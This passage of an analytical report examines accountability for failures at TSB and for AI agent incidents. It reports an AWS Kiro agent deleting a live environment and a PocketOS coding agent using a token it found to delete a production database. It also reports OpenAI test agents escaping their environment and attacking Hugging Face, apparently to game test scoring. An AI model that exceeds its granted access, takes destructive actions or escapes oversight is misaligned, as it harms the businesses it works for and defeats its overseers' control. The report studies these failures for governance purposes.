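| Confirmations from critical suppliers | Nearly all mentioned outstanding tasks or tests | Ask what was outstanding, and whether SABIS had questioned the answers |
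| Suppliers' contracts that met the PRA's rules | A contract doesn't show that a supplier is keeping to it | Find out how SABIS tested and monitored its suppliers |
| SABIS's general ability to run the platform | The few services already running on it had all had problems | Formally reassess SABIS in the light of those problems |

Abarca had plenty of warning about the last two. In October 2017 he and other executives reported that testing had missed faults in the early services and that recovery was too slow. The same month, a report to the board raised the concern that TSB still couldn't understand the risks it faced from SABIS and its suppliers. In February 2018 SABIS still hadn't finished its system for managing those suppliers.

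Several facts count in Abarca's favour. He had been instrumental in postponing the move in 2017, and SABIS finished the outstanding tests mentioned in its letter on 17 April. Outside consultants had produced more than 40 reports on the project. The PRA did not find him dishonest or reckless. It tested whether his conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job, a standard that allows for honest mistakes. Because he settled, no tribunal examined whether the PRA had applied that standard fairly.

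The PRA's reasoning about the letter is persuasive. An executive about to do something irreversible should want to know what has been done, and a supplier under pressure to meet a date will nearly always say it expects to be ready. But the four steps might not have prevented the disaster. A second letter from SABIS could have been just as confident as the first, since neither SABIS nor TSB saw a danger in testing only one data centre. TSB's computing department accepted the proposal to test only one, yet the PRA did not list this among Abarca's failings. Its findings against him were about outsourcing, where his written duties were especially clear.

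### Who else was responsible

In December 2022, the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million. Without a 30% discount for settling, the total would have been £69.5 million. The PRA set Abarca's fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then applied the same discount, so he paid a little over a tenth of a year's income.

Neither regulator has announced a fine for anyone else. Paul Pester, the chief executive, resigned after the failures (Kelly, *TSB's Paul Pester Announces Resignation Following IT Failures*). Another senior manager, whom the PRA did not name, shared responsibility for TSB's compliance with the outsourcing rules. The directors had approved the timetable, and the FCA found that they had not sufficiently challenged how ambitious it was or why the project kept falling behind. They had some excuse over SABIS, since they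 had relied on Abarca's statement and their papers didn't include the letter. But even without the letter, they could have asked why the project would meet its next deadline after missing the previous one.

SABIS paid no fine either. The outsourcing rules placed the duty on the bank, and the PRA wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

Regulators did hold an executive accountable under the regime, which no regulator managed at BP or Equifax. But the more precisely a bank describes one person's job, the easier it is to punish that person and spare colleagues with vaguer responsibilities. A chief executive is responsible for the whole bank, so it is harder to say which particular step he should have taken.

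### Does naming people change what they do?

Official reviews have been favourable. In the PRA's evaluation, published in December 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own supervisor and had reason to give a favourable answer. A 2019 FCA review of banks found that managers took their accountability seriously, but that firms often couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

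Enforcement cases are rare. Abarca's was the first under the conduct rules that apply only to senior managers, and it came seven years after those rules took effect. The other well-known case is against Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on him over a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley was penalised for things he did himself, while Abarca was penalised for failing to supervise, which is much rarer.

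Supporters of the regime argue that successful deterrence would produce few cases. A manager who has signed to accept responsibility for an area asks more questions about it, and so prevents breaches that regulators would otherwise punish. Much of the effect would also be invisible to outsiders, for example when a candidate turns down a job because the bank won't give her enough staff to do it properly.

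Critics think regulators can't prove their cases or don't try hard enough. Regulators took five years to fine Abarca, so managers may reasonably conclude that their own risk of being fined is small.

Firms have continued to have serious failures, which suggests that managers' care doesn't explain the shortage of cases against them. In 2024 the FCA fined Starling Bank £29 million for weak controls against financial crime, and the two regulators fined Citigroup's London trading business about £62 million after a trader's mistaken order led to $1.4 billion of unintended sales. Both failures happened well after 2016, and the regulators announced no penalty for a senior manager in either case.

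That counts against deterrence as the main explanation, though it doesn't show that regulators were timid. A firm can break a rule even though its managers took reasonable steps, and the standard exists to protect those managers. The TSB case is more direct evidence. When Abarca signed his statement, the regime had been in force for two years and he knew exactly which risk he was responsible for, but this didn't make him ask for a second letter.

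Researchers could learn more by comparing banks, which joined the regime in 2016, with firms that joined in 2019. Even then, it would be hard to separate the regime's effects from those of other changes in banking after the financial crisis.

Managers have changed how they keep records. Many firms have "reasonable steps frameworks", which set out how a manager should supervise an area and keep evidence of having done so. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that a number of firms are now revisiting these frameworks. Some of this work is real supervision and some is preparation for a future investigation, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

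### A named person for models

The PRA has applied the same idea to models. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, covers banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Much of it resembles America's SR 11-7, but the PRA also asks each bank to give a suitable senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk, and to record this in that person's statement of responsibilities.

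The manager should make sure that independent validation takes place, that the validators have enough resources and that somebody fixes the problems they find. If JPMorgan's London office had been under such a rule in 2012, one identifiable executive would have had to answer for the approval of Hagan's model.

SS1/23 sets out the PRA's expectations, not rules, so departing from it isn't automatically a breach. But once a manager's statement of responsibilities includes model risk, the PRA can ask whether she took reasonable steps to control it. She may have no authority over the traders or lenders who use the models, and security chiefs make the same complaint about their own jobs. SS1/23 partly addresses this by leaving the models' owners and users responsible for their part.

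It also defines models more broadly than SR 11-7 did, so a method with qualitative output can count as one. Unlike the new American guidance, it may therefore cover a system that produces text.

### Who answers for a bank's AI

British regulators have decided not to write special rules for AI in finance. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they consider that existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime and SS1/23, already apply to it. David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in October 2025 that individuals in financial firms were already answerable for harm their firms' AI did to consumers.

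In January 2026 the Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators and the Treasury were not doing enough about the risks of AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers should have when their firms use AI. Abarca's case depended on this question. A manager can know that she is accountable for an AI system without knowing how much checking would count as reasonable.

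In its reply that April, the FCA pointed to its 2024 explanation of how the existing rules apply, according to Regulation Tomorrow. But its own Mills Review of the future of AI in retail finance warned that the Senior Managers Regime would come under increasing pressure as AI changes from a tool that helps staff into a system that acts for the firm, according to Freshfields (2026). Even so, the regime will stay as it is, and A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* predicts only clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI.

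The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. They cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and keeping services running (LawFuel, *Law & AI*, 2026). A month later, David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the examples did little to clarify what regulators expect (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). The following week, the FCA reminded firms that use agentic AI that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

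The FCA's position is sound but incomplete. A bank chooses whether to use an AI agent and what to let it do, so the bank's managers should answer for the results. If a lender's agent started promising borrowers payment holidays that the lender had never approved, the head of collections couldn't defend herself by producing a letter in which the developer expressed confidence in its product. But TSB could have learnt most of what it needed to know by testing its second data centre before the move, whereas an agent that handles thousands of different conversations may pass every test and then do something nobody thought to test for. With so few cases about reasonable steps, managers have little to help them judge how much testing and monitoring would be enough.

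The government wants to make the regime less of a burden. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed to remove the yearly certification of less senior staff from statute, so that regulators could design a lighter process, and to reduce the number of senior roles that need advance approval. The regulators proposed to let firms submit updated statements of responsibilities less often. Firms would still name a manager for each area. But a bank can give an AI agent a new task in an afternoon, and the regulators' record of who is responsible for that task could be months out of date.

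## An AI agent inside Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents computing power to other companies, let an AI agent change a live system, which then went down for about 13 hours. The failure was small, but Amazon and some of its employees gave different explanations for it, and different people would be accountable under each.

### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

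The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that AWS launched in July 2025 and sells by subscription. A user describes a task, and Kiro can write the code and carry out the steps itself. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup the service ran on.

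The newspaper published this in February 2026, and AWS replied publicly the next day. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, had failed. The failure affected only one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer had contacted AWS about it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* quotes a fuller statement, in which AWS said the region was one of its two in mainland China. Customers' own servers, storage and databases kept running.

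A far worse AWS outage two months earlier lasted 15 hours and disrupted ChatGPT, Snapchat and Venmo, among others. Amazon blamed it on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Amazon accepts that Kiro was involved in the December interruption, though it calls this a coincidence, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It described the interruption as brief but did not give its length or mention the deletion in its public statement, so it has not contradicted the newspaper on either point.

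The two sides disagree about the cause and about whether this was the second such event. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant, had been involved in an earlier disruption. Amazon first told the newspaper that the earlier incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the earlier incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Both sides therefore accept that there was an earlier incident, but disagree about which division it happened in.

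### Agent, engineer or management

People could describe the deletion in at least three ways, and all three could be true at once.

| Description | Who has to answer | What gets fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a bad choice | The team that builds Kiro, and the firm that trained the model inside it | The agent's training and instructions |
| An engineer had too much access | The engineer, and whoever granted the access | That role's permissions, and staff training |
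| Management set the conditions | The executives who decided how agents may work and pressed staff to use them | Approval rules, limits on agents, and what the company measures |

Blaming the agent and blaming the engineer are both technical explanations. Amazon built Kiro, employed the engineer and wrote the rules, so it could not blame another organization as Thiokol and NASA each could. But it had a commercial reason to blame a badly configured role rather than Kiro, because a fault in Kiro would have worried the customers who pay for it. The badly configured role may still be the right explanation.

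The phrase "user error" doesn't make clear who the user was. A role is a bundle of permissions that a company attaches to a person or a program, and engineers at large companies often don't configure their own. If somebody else gave this engineer too much access, the person who made the mistake wasn't the one using Kiro. Amazon's statements don't identify who configured the role. Readers will naturally assume the user was the engineer, which puts the engineer in Elish's moral crumple zone, although Amazon never named the engineer or mentioned any punishment.

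The engineer's share of the blame also depends on what Kiro asked. AWS told CRN that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting, and that users configure which actions it may take. The engineer may have approved the deletion without reading the request properly, or may have set Kiro up so that it didn't ask. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in both incidents engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was approving each step. "User error" is a fair description if the engineer approved a clear request to delete a live system, but a poor one if the whole team let Kiro run unattended and its managers knew.

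### What management had decided

Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions. A tool therefore can't do anything that the engineer couldn't, but engineers hold many permissions that they hardly ever use. An engineer with permission to delete a live environment might do so twice a year, after checking with colleagues. An agent working under the same role has that permission during every task, including tasks where nobody would have considered deleting anything.

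The second decision was about approval. The employees said another person normally had to approve this kind of change, but the engineers in these two incidents didn't need anyone's approval. Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, and gave staff more training.

The Decoder suggests that these new safeguards are hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of simple user error. Amazon reasonably answers that it reviews every incident, however small, and tries to learn from it. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, partly because companies would otherwise be afraid to make repairs. So the new reviews don't prove that anyone at AWS had been careless, but they do show that managers had the power to prevent the failure, because an engineer can't make peer review compulsory for a whole division.

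The third decision was to set a target for AI use. Employees said Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and closely tracked whether they did. The target covered AI tools in general, not only Kiro. Amazon said it wanted its employees to benefit from efficiency gains.

The adoption target is the weakest part of the case against Amazon's managers. It was a management decision, like BP's target for cutting costs at its refineries, because an executive picks a number and people lower down change how they work to reach it. But a developer could meet Amazon's target by asking for help with one small program a week, and the target didn't require anyone to use an agent on a live system. There is also no public evidence that the engineer used Kiro in December because of the target.

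The stronger criticism is about what managers chose to measure. A company that tracks how many developers use AI each week could also track how often an agent changes a live system without a second person's approval. If AWS had tracked this, someone might have noticed the missing approval before December. Similarly, the bonus scheme at BP's refinery rewarded a low injury rate but ignored overdue safety tasks.

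Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times identified the executives who made these decisions. Neither mentioned any law broken or penalty paid, so people outside the company had little reason to ask for names. At TSB, the bank's own documents named the owner of the risk that later caused the trouble, so the regulator knew whom to investigate first.

### Was it an alignment failure?

The few public details about Kiro's task don't clearly show that the agent pursued something its user hadn't intended. Engineers often delete a broken environment and rebuild it from a saved description, because this can be quicker and safer than repairing it piece by piece. Kiro may have been attempting the repair the engineer wanted, but by a method that was wrong for a service in use. That would be a mistake in judgement of the kind a new employee might make.

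The case for calling it an alignment failure is that users intend many things they never write down. The engineer surely wanted Cost Explorer to keep working, and an agent that takes it offline to complete a task has ignored part of what its user wanted. To choose between these readings, an investigator would need the engineer's instructions, including any limits, and the information Kiro had about whether customers were using the environment. Amazon wrote an internal report on the outage but didn't release it.

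Amazon's main argument is that the same thing could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This avoids the question, but it is true in one important sense, because a system that checks permissions will carry out a deletion whether a person, a script or an agent orders it. The outage of October 2025 showed that ordinary automation can do much more damage.

The argument is about what could happen, but managers also need to know how often it would. Suppose engineers with a certain role wrongly delete something once in 10,000 tasks, and an agent with the same role does so once in 1,000. If these invented figures were right, the role could be acceptable for people but too risky for the agent, which makes the mistake ten times as often. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published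 no figures, so outsiders can't check.

Kiro also differs from a script in who chose the method. A script deletes what its author specified, but according to the newspaper's sources, Kiro, rather than anyone at AWS, chose to delete the environment.

Even if Amazon is right, its argument defends Kiro but not the company's management. If anybody with that role could have taken Cost Explorer down by accident, the role was already dangerous before Amazon introduced Kiro, and managers had left it that way.

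### The shopping site in March 2026

In early March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. In the worst, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, used a weekly operations meeting for a "deep dive" into the failures.

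A document prepared for that meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. CNBC reported that Treadwell had also acknowledged that "best practices and safeguards" for using generative AI were not yet fully established. This was a managerial explanation from one of the few people with the authority to act on it.

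Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called the cause user error, but admitted that "our systems allowed" the error to have a wider effect than it should have.

Amazon's reply covers outages in a single week, while the words deleted from the draft described a trend over several months, so both could be accurate. Removing claims that the evidence doesn't support is part of a reviewer's job, but the reply doesn't show that the claim about the trend was unsupported.

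Amazon blamed user error both in December, when an agent acted with an engineer's permissions, and in March, when an engineer acted on a tool's advice. If employees are at fault both for letting the AI act and for following its advice, it is hard to think of a failure that Amazon would call an AI error. An employer can reasonably expect engineers to check advice before acting on it, but if it also presses them to use the tool, it should tell them how much checking it expects and give them time to do it.

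Amazon disputes the reported remedy. In *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the Financial Times reported that Treadwell's briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon says it has no such requirement, according to Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026). Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents the extra reviews as fact and recommends that other companies copy them.

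The evidence of a broader change is better. Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" on roughly 335 critical retail systems, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. NDTV, citing Business Insider, adds that engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. If that rule covered every change, with or without AI, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI. A general rule would arguably also be better than an AI-specific one, because engineers wouldn't have to declare whether they had used an AI tool and would have no reason to hide it.

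The Amazon executives who order more reviews also decide how many people are left to do them. The company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Nobody has published evidence that the cuts caused the March outages, but blaming the engineer leaves the staffing decision unexamined.

Amazon has kept giving agents work on live systems. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes how the team that runs Kiro's servers uses an agent to investigate alarms. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent wrote a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and an engineer then decided what to do. Almost 97% of the agent's actions only read information, and the team can put the rest behind extra controls. Somarouthu works on Kiro and has a reason to praise it, but the design is sensible because an agent that can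 only read can't delete anything.

In August 2026 AWS released Kiro Crew, which lets developers give several agents jobs such as investigating incidents or moving software to a new system, and leave them to work without active supervision, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). Each company that uses it has to decide what the agents may change unsupervised.

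### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Amazon was using its own agent. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, had bought its agent from other companies when it had an accident on 24 April 2026. It was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data on servers run by Railway, a cloud company.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of PocketOS's system, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found a Railway token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer and used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS was down for 30 hours and that the newest copy it could restore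 was three months old. The company's founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data within days.

This case is a stronger candidate for an alignment failure than the Kiro case, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or to look for another password. But the agent also seems to have been wrong about a fact. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote "I guessed instead of verifying" and said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging.

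Crane called this answer a written confession, which gives it too much weight, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of a mistake whether or not the explanation is correct. A confession from an agent also does not make anyone accountable, since no one can fine or dismiss an agent.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, he criticised Railway even more than the agent because Railway's system accepted the deletion without requiring confirmation and kept backups on the same volume as the data.

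Railway accepted part of the blame. In the company's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent decided on the deletion by itself, and the token gave it the widest access available. But Abdelwahab admitted that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind of token to choose. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program's deletion took effect at once. Railway has since given programs the same 48 hours. Days after the accident, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

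Amazon and PocketOS each gave an explanation that suited them. Amazon blamed the user of the agent it sold, and PocketOS, as a user, blamed its suppliers. Crane has a fair point that a small firm can't inspect everything it buys, and he wrote that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known the token could delete live data. PocketOS also couldn't retrain Claude or redesign Railway's system. But it could have kept a recent backup with another company, and at a start-up that size, that decision was the founder's.

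## OpenAI, the Hugging Face attack and the White House accord

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out onto the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. PocketOS could blame the companies that had sold it an agent, but OpenAI could not blame a supplier because it had trained the models, built the test environment and set the tests itself.

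METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Nobody had asked them to break into another company, so the attack is a much clearer alignment failure than Kiro's deletion at Amazon. OpenAI calls it "misaligned model activity". The dispute is whether to blame the models or OpenAI's decision to test them as it did.

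### California's account and OpenAI's

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* explains the attack in purely managerial terms. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It attributes that choice to a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

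One of Bonta's complaints is that OpenAI runs experiments without the safeguards it builds into its released models. Laboratories remove safeguards because they can't measure what a model is capable of if the safeguards keep stopping it. But without them, a company has to rely on the test environment and whoever is monitoring it. Removing them was therefore defensible only if OpenAI had made the environment secure, and Bonta alleges that it hadn't.

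OpenAI's reply is mostly technical. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company's objection that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI also said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened the safeguards on its research systems and set up a framework for disclosing similar incidents.

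No laboratory can reliably train a model to pursue only what its developer intended. But misalignment at other laboratories doesn't show whether they test dangerous models in environments as leaky as OpenAI's. The argument may even help Bonta, because if the whole industry knew that models behave like this, OpenAI can hardly have been surprised.

American courts have also long refused to treat common practice as a complete defence. In 1932 an appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios then, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

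The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. According to Bonta, the company admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI calls its effort "extensive and transparent". A technical report can explain how the agents escaped but leave out who approved the tests and what they had been told. Evidence of that is more likely to be in the company's internal messages.

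### What California must prove

Bonta makes two main legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice and so covers far more than cheating competitors. The second is public nuisance, an older idea that lets the state act against anyone who unreasonably interferes with something the public shares, such as clean air or a safe road. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

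The unfair competition claim requires the least proof of what OpenAI knew. Bonta says the company misled the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring that it didn't provide. To prove this, he must show that its statements were likely to deceive people, but not that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive them. If he argues that OpenAI's practices were "unlawful" because they broke another statute, he must also prove whatever state of mind that statute requires. Deliberate misconduct can increase the penalty.

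A public nuisance claim may require proof that the company actually knew of the danger. In California's case against makers of lead paint, the courts held the companies liable because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Showing that they should have known wasn't enough. That case was about products in other people's houses, so a judge might not apply the same rule to a company's own experiments. But Bonta seems to have prepared for a judge who does, since he accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing its models without adequate safeguards.

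He also states in his complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The two verbs have different legal consequences, because OpenAI knew about the problem if someone read the signs and carried on, whereas failing to read them would be bad management but weaker evidence of knowledge.

A defence that the agents acted independently probably won't work. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, which is why so much of the case depends on foreseeability. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI also faces a class action over the attack under California's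 computer intrusion law.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people lost because of them, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the judge counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two OpenAI companies in the suit, the penalties would be $400,000, which is trivial for a business that investors valued at about $1.4 trillion. The total could be far higher if the judge counted misleading statements. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants and ordered the company to pay $344 million, at $1,250 per violation. An appeals court later cut that to $302 million.

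Hugging Face may get no money from the suit. Under the Unfair Competition Law, courts generally return only money that the defendant obtained from its victims, and the money Hugging Face spent on cleaning up didn't go to OpenAI. The order to change OpenAI's practices could therefore matter most. A judge could, for example, forbid OpenAI from running certain tests until it had proper monitoring, and punish it if it disobeyed.

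### Two companies in one suit, a chief executive in the other

California's suit names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unidentified defendants ("Does 1–100"), whom the state can try to name later. It doesn't name an executive. Bonta could have tried to sue one, because the Unfair Competition Law also applies to individuals, but he would have needed evidence of what that person did. He complains that OpenAI has given him very little.

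In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Smalley reports that the suit accuses them of releasing ChatGPT when they knew it could harm consumers. American courts usually hold an executive liable for a company's deceptive practices if he took part in them, or if he knew about them and could have controlled them. A chief executive is easier to connect to the release of the company's main product, which he promotes in public, than to the settings of a test environment that few people outside the company had heard of.

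The case with the clearer managerial explanation names no manager. Florida's approach of naming Altman at least forces a court to examine what one person knew and decided, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Drizly's chief executive. But naming a company's most famous person is also good publicity for an elected attorney general, and it doesn't show that this person made the decision at issue. At OpenAI, the people who approved the July tests may be several levels below Altman. Neither suit has led to a penalty.

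### Was it really foreseeable?

Disasters look more predictable to people who know they happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those deciding in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants saw the same evidence but also learned that a flood had occurred, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Warning people about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

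A judge would probably decide the unfair competition claim without a jury, but Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich found the same bias among American federal magistrate judges in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001).

The best protection against hindsight is to consider only the information OpenAI had before July. Bonta's evidence varies a lot in how well it meets this test.

| Evidence | Did it exist before the attack? | What it could show |
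|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks | Yes, for nearly ten years | It understood the general danger |
| Staff concerns about the security of its models | Yes, by some months | Executives heard objections and went ahead |
| Signs that agents had left the test environment | Yes, by some weeks | It had notice of this very problem, if anyone read them |
| More than 80 losses of control | Unclear without a date for each | A pattern, if enough of them came before July |
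| Similar attacks identified since July | OpenAI did not know of them at the time | How bad the monitoring was, but not what OpenAI knew |

The public warnings are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. A company can warn for years that criminals will use AI to break into computers without expecting its own agents to do so during a test. No one can weigh the 80 losses of control without knowing their dates. If OpenAI found most of them by searching its records after July, those cases don't show what it knew at the time.

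The staff concerns are better evidence. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI had ignored them months before the attack. Duball writes that executives called for faster testing in company emails seen by the newspaper, and that the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks. But a large AI company probably receives many internal warnings, most of which may never come true. To judge the executives fairly, a court would need to know how specific the staff's warnings were, and how many equally alarming ones had not come true. Few warnings are as specific as the one in the Texas City refinery's business plan, which forecast a death.

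The signs from the weeks before the attack could settle whether it was foreseeable. An agent that leaves its test environment and uses somebody else's computers has already done most of what OpenAI was supposed to prevent, so OpenAI could have expected a worse incident without hindsight. Legal liability normally depends on whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so OpenAI need not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular. If Bonta can prove that the signs were in records OpenAI's staff were supposed to check, his argument seems strong. "Entirely foreseeable" would still be an exaggeration, since nobody has shown that OpenAI expected hundreds of agents to act together.

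### One page and four layers

On 29 September 2026, seven weeks before California sued, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Amazon didn't sign. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company rather than Altman. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.

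The accord fits on one page and calls for "four layers of controls and audits". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through them:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do, and whether they do what their developers intend, during both training and use. These should make sure, among other things, that models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
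- An internal team with the power to check that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same things.
- An independent committee of the board, which oversees all this and receives reports from the auditors and the people running the controls.

The signatories clearly had the summer's attacks in mind. With all four layers in place in July, OpenAI's internal team should have noticed that nobody was reading the logs, and the board committee should have heard about it. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI already had policies on testing and broke them. If he is right, another internal policy wouldn't have helped much, and the most useful layer would have been the auditor, who doesn't report to the people under time pressure.

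The White House published a schedule on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to convene the board committee.

Companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. The board committee may also hold its first meeting after somebody else has chosen the auditor. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

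### Sarbanes-Oxley, layer by layer

The accord resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed over false accounts. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, had told Congress that he wasn't an accountant. He was in effect treating the accounts as a technical matter for specialists, and Congress responded by requiring chief executives to sign for them.

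Section 302 requires both the chief executive and the chief financial officer of a publicly traded company to certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that the accounts give a fair picture of the business. They must also accept responsibility for the company's controls and confirm that they have recently evaluated them and told the auditors and the board about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

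Section 906 requires a second signature, backed by criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is wilful, the limits rise to 20 years and $5 million.

| Layer of the accord | Nearest rule for company accounts | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Managers must assess their controls every year and publish the result; two executives certify | The accord has no published assessment and no certificate |
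| Internal team | The Act doesn't require one, but the New York Stock Exchange requires internal auditors | The accord goes further than the Act itself |
| Outside auditor | At larger companies, an auditor must give an opinion on the controls; a public board licenses, inspects and disciplines auditors | Nobody licenses or inspects AI auditors |
| Board committee | Independent directors must hire, pay and oversee the auditor, and stock exchanges must remove companies that don't comply | Under the accord the committee oversees the auditor, but nothing happens to a company without one |

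The rules on auditors were a direct response to Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for it, so the firm had good reason not to upset Enron's managers. Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The accord wouldn't prevent an AI company from hiring as its auditor a firm that also tests its models for a fee or advises it on safety.

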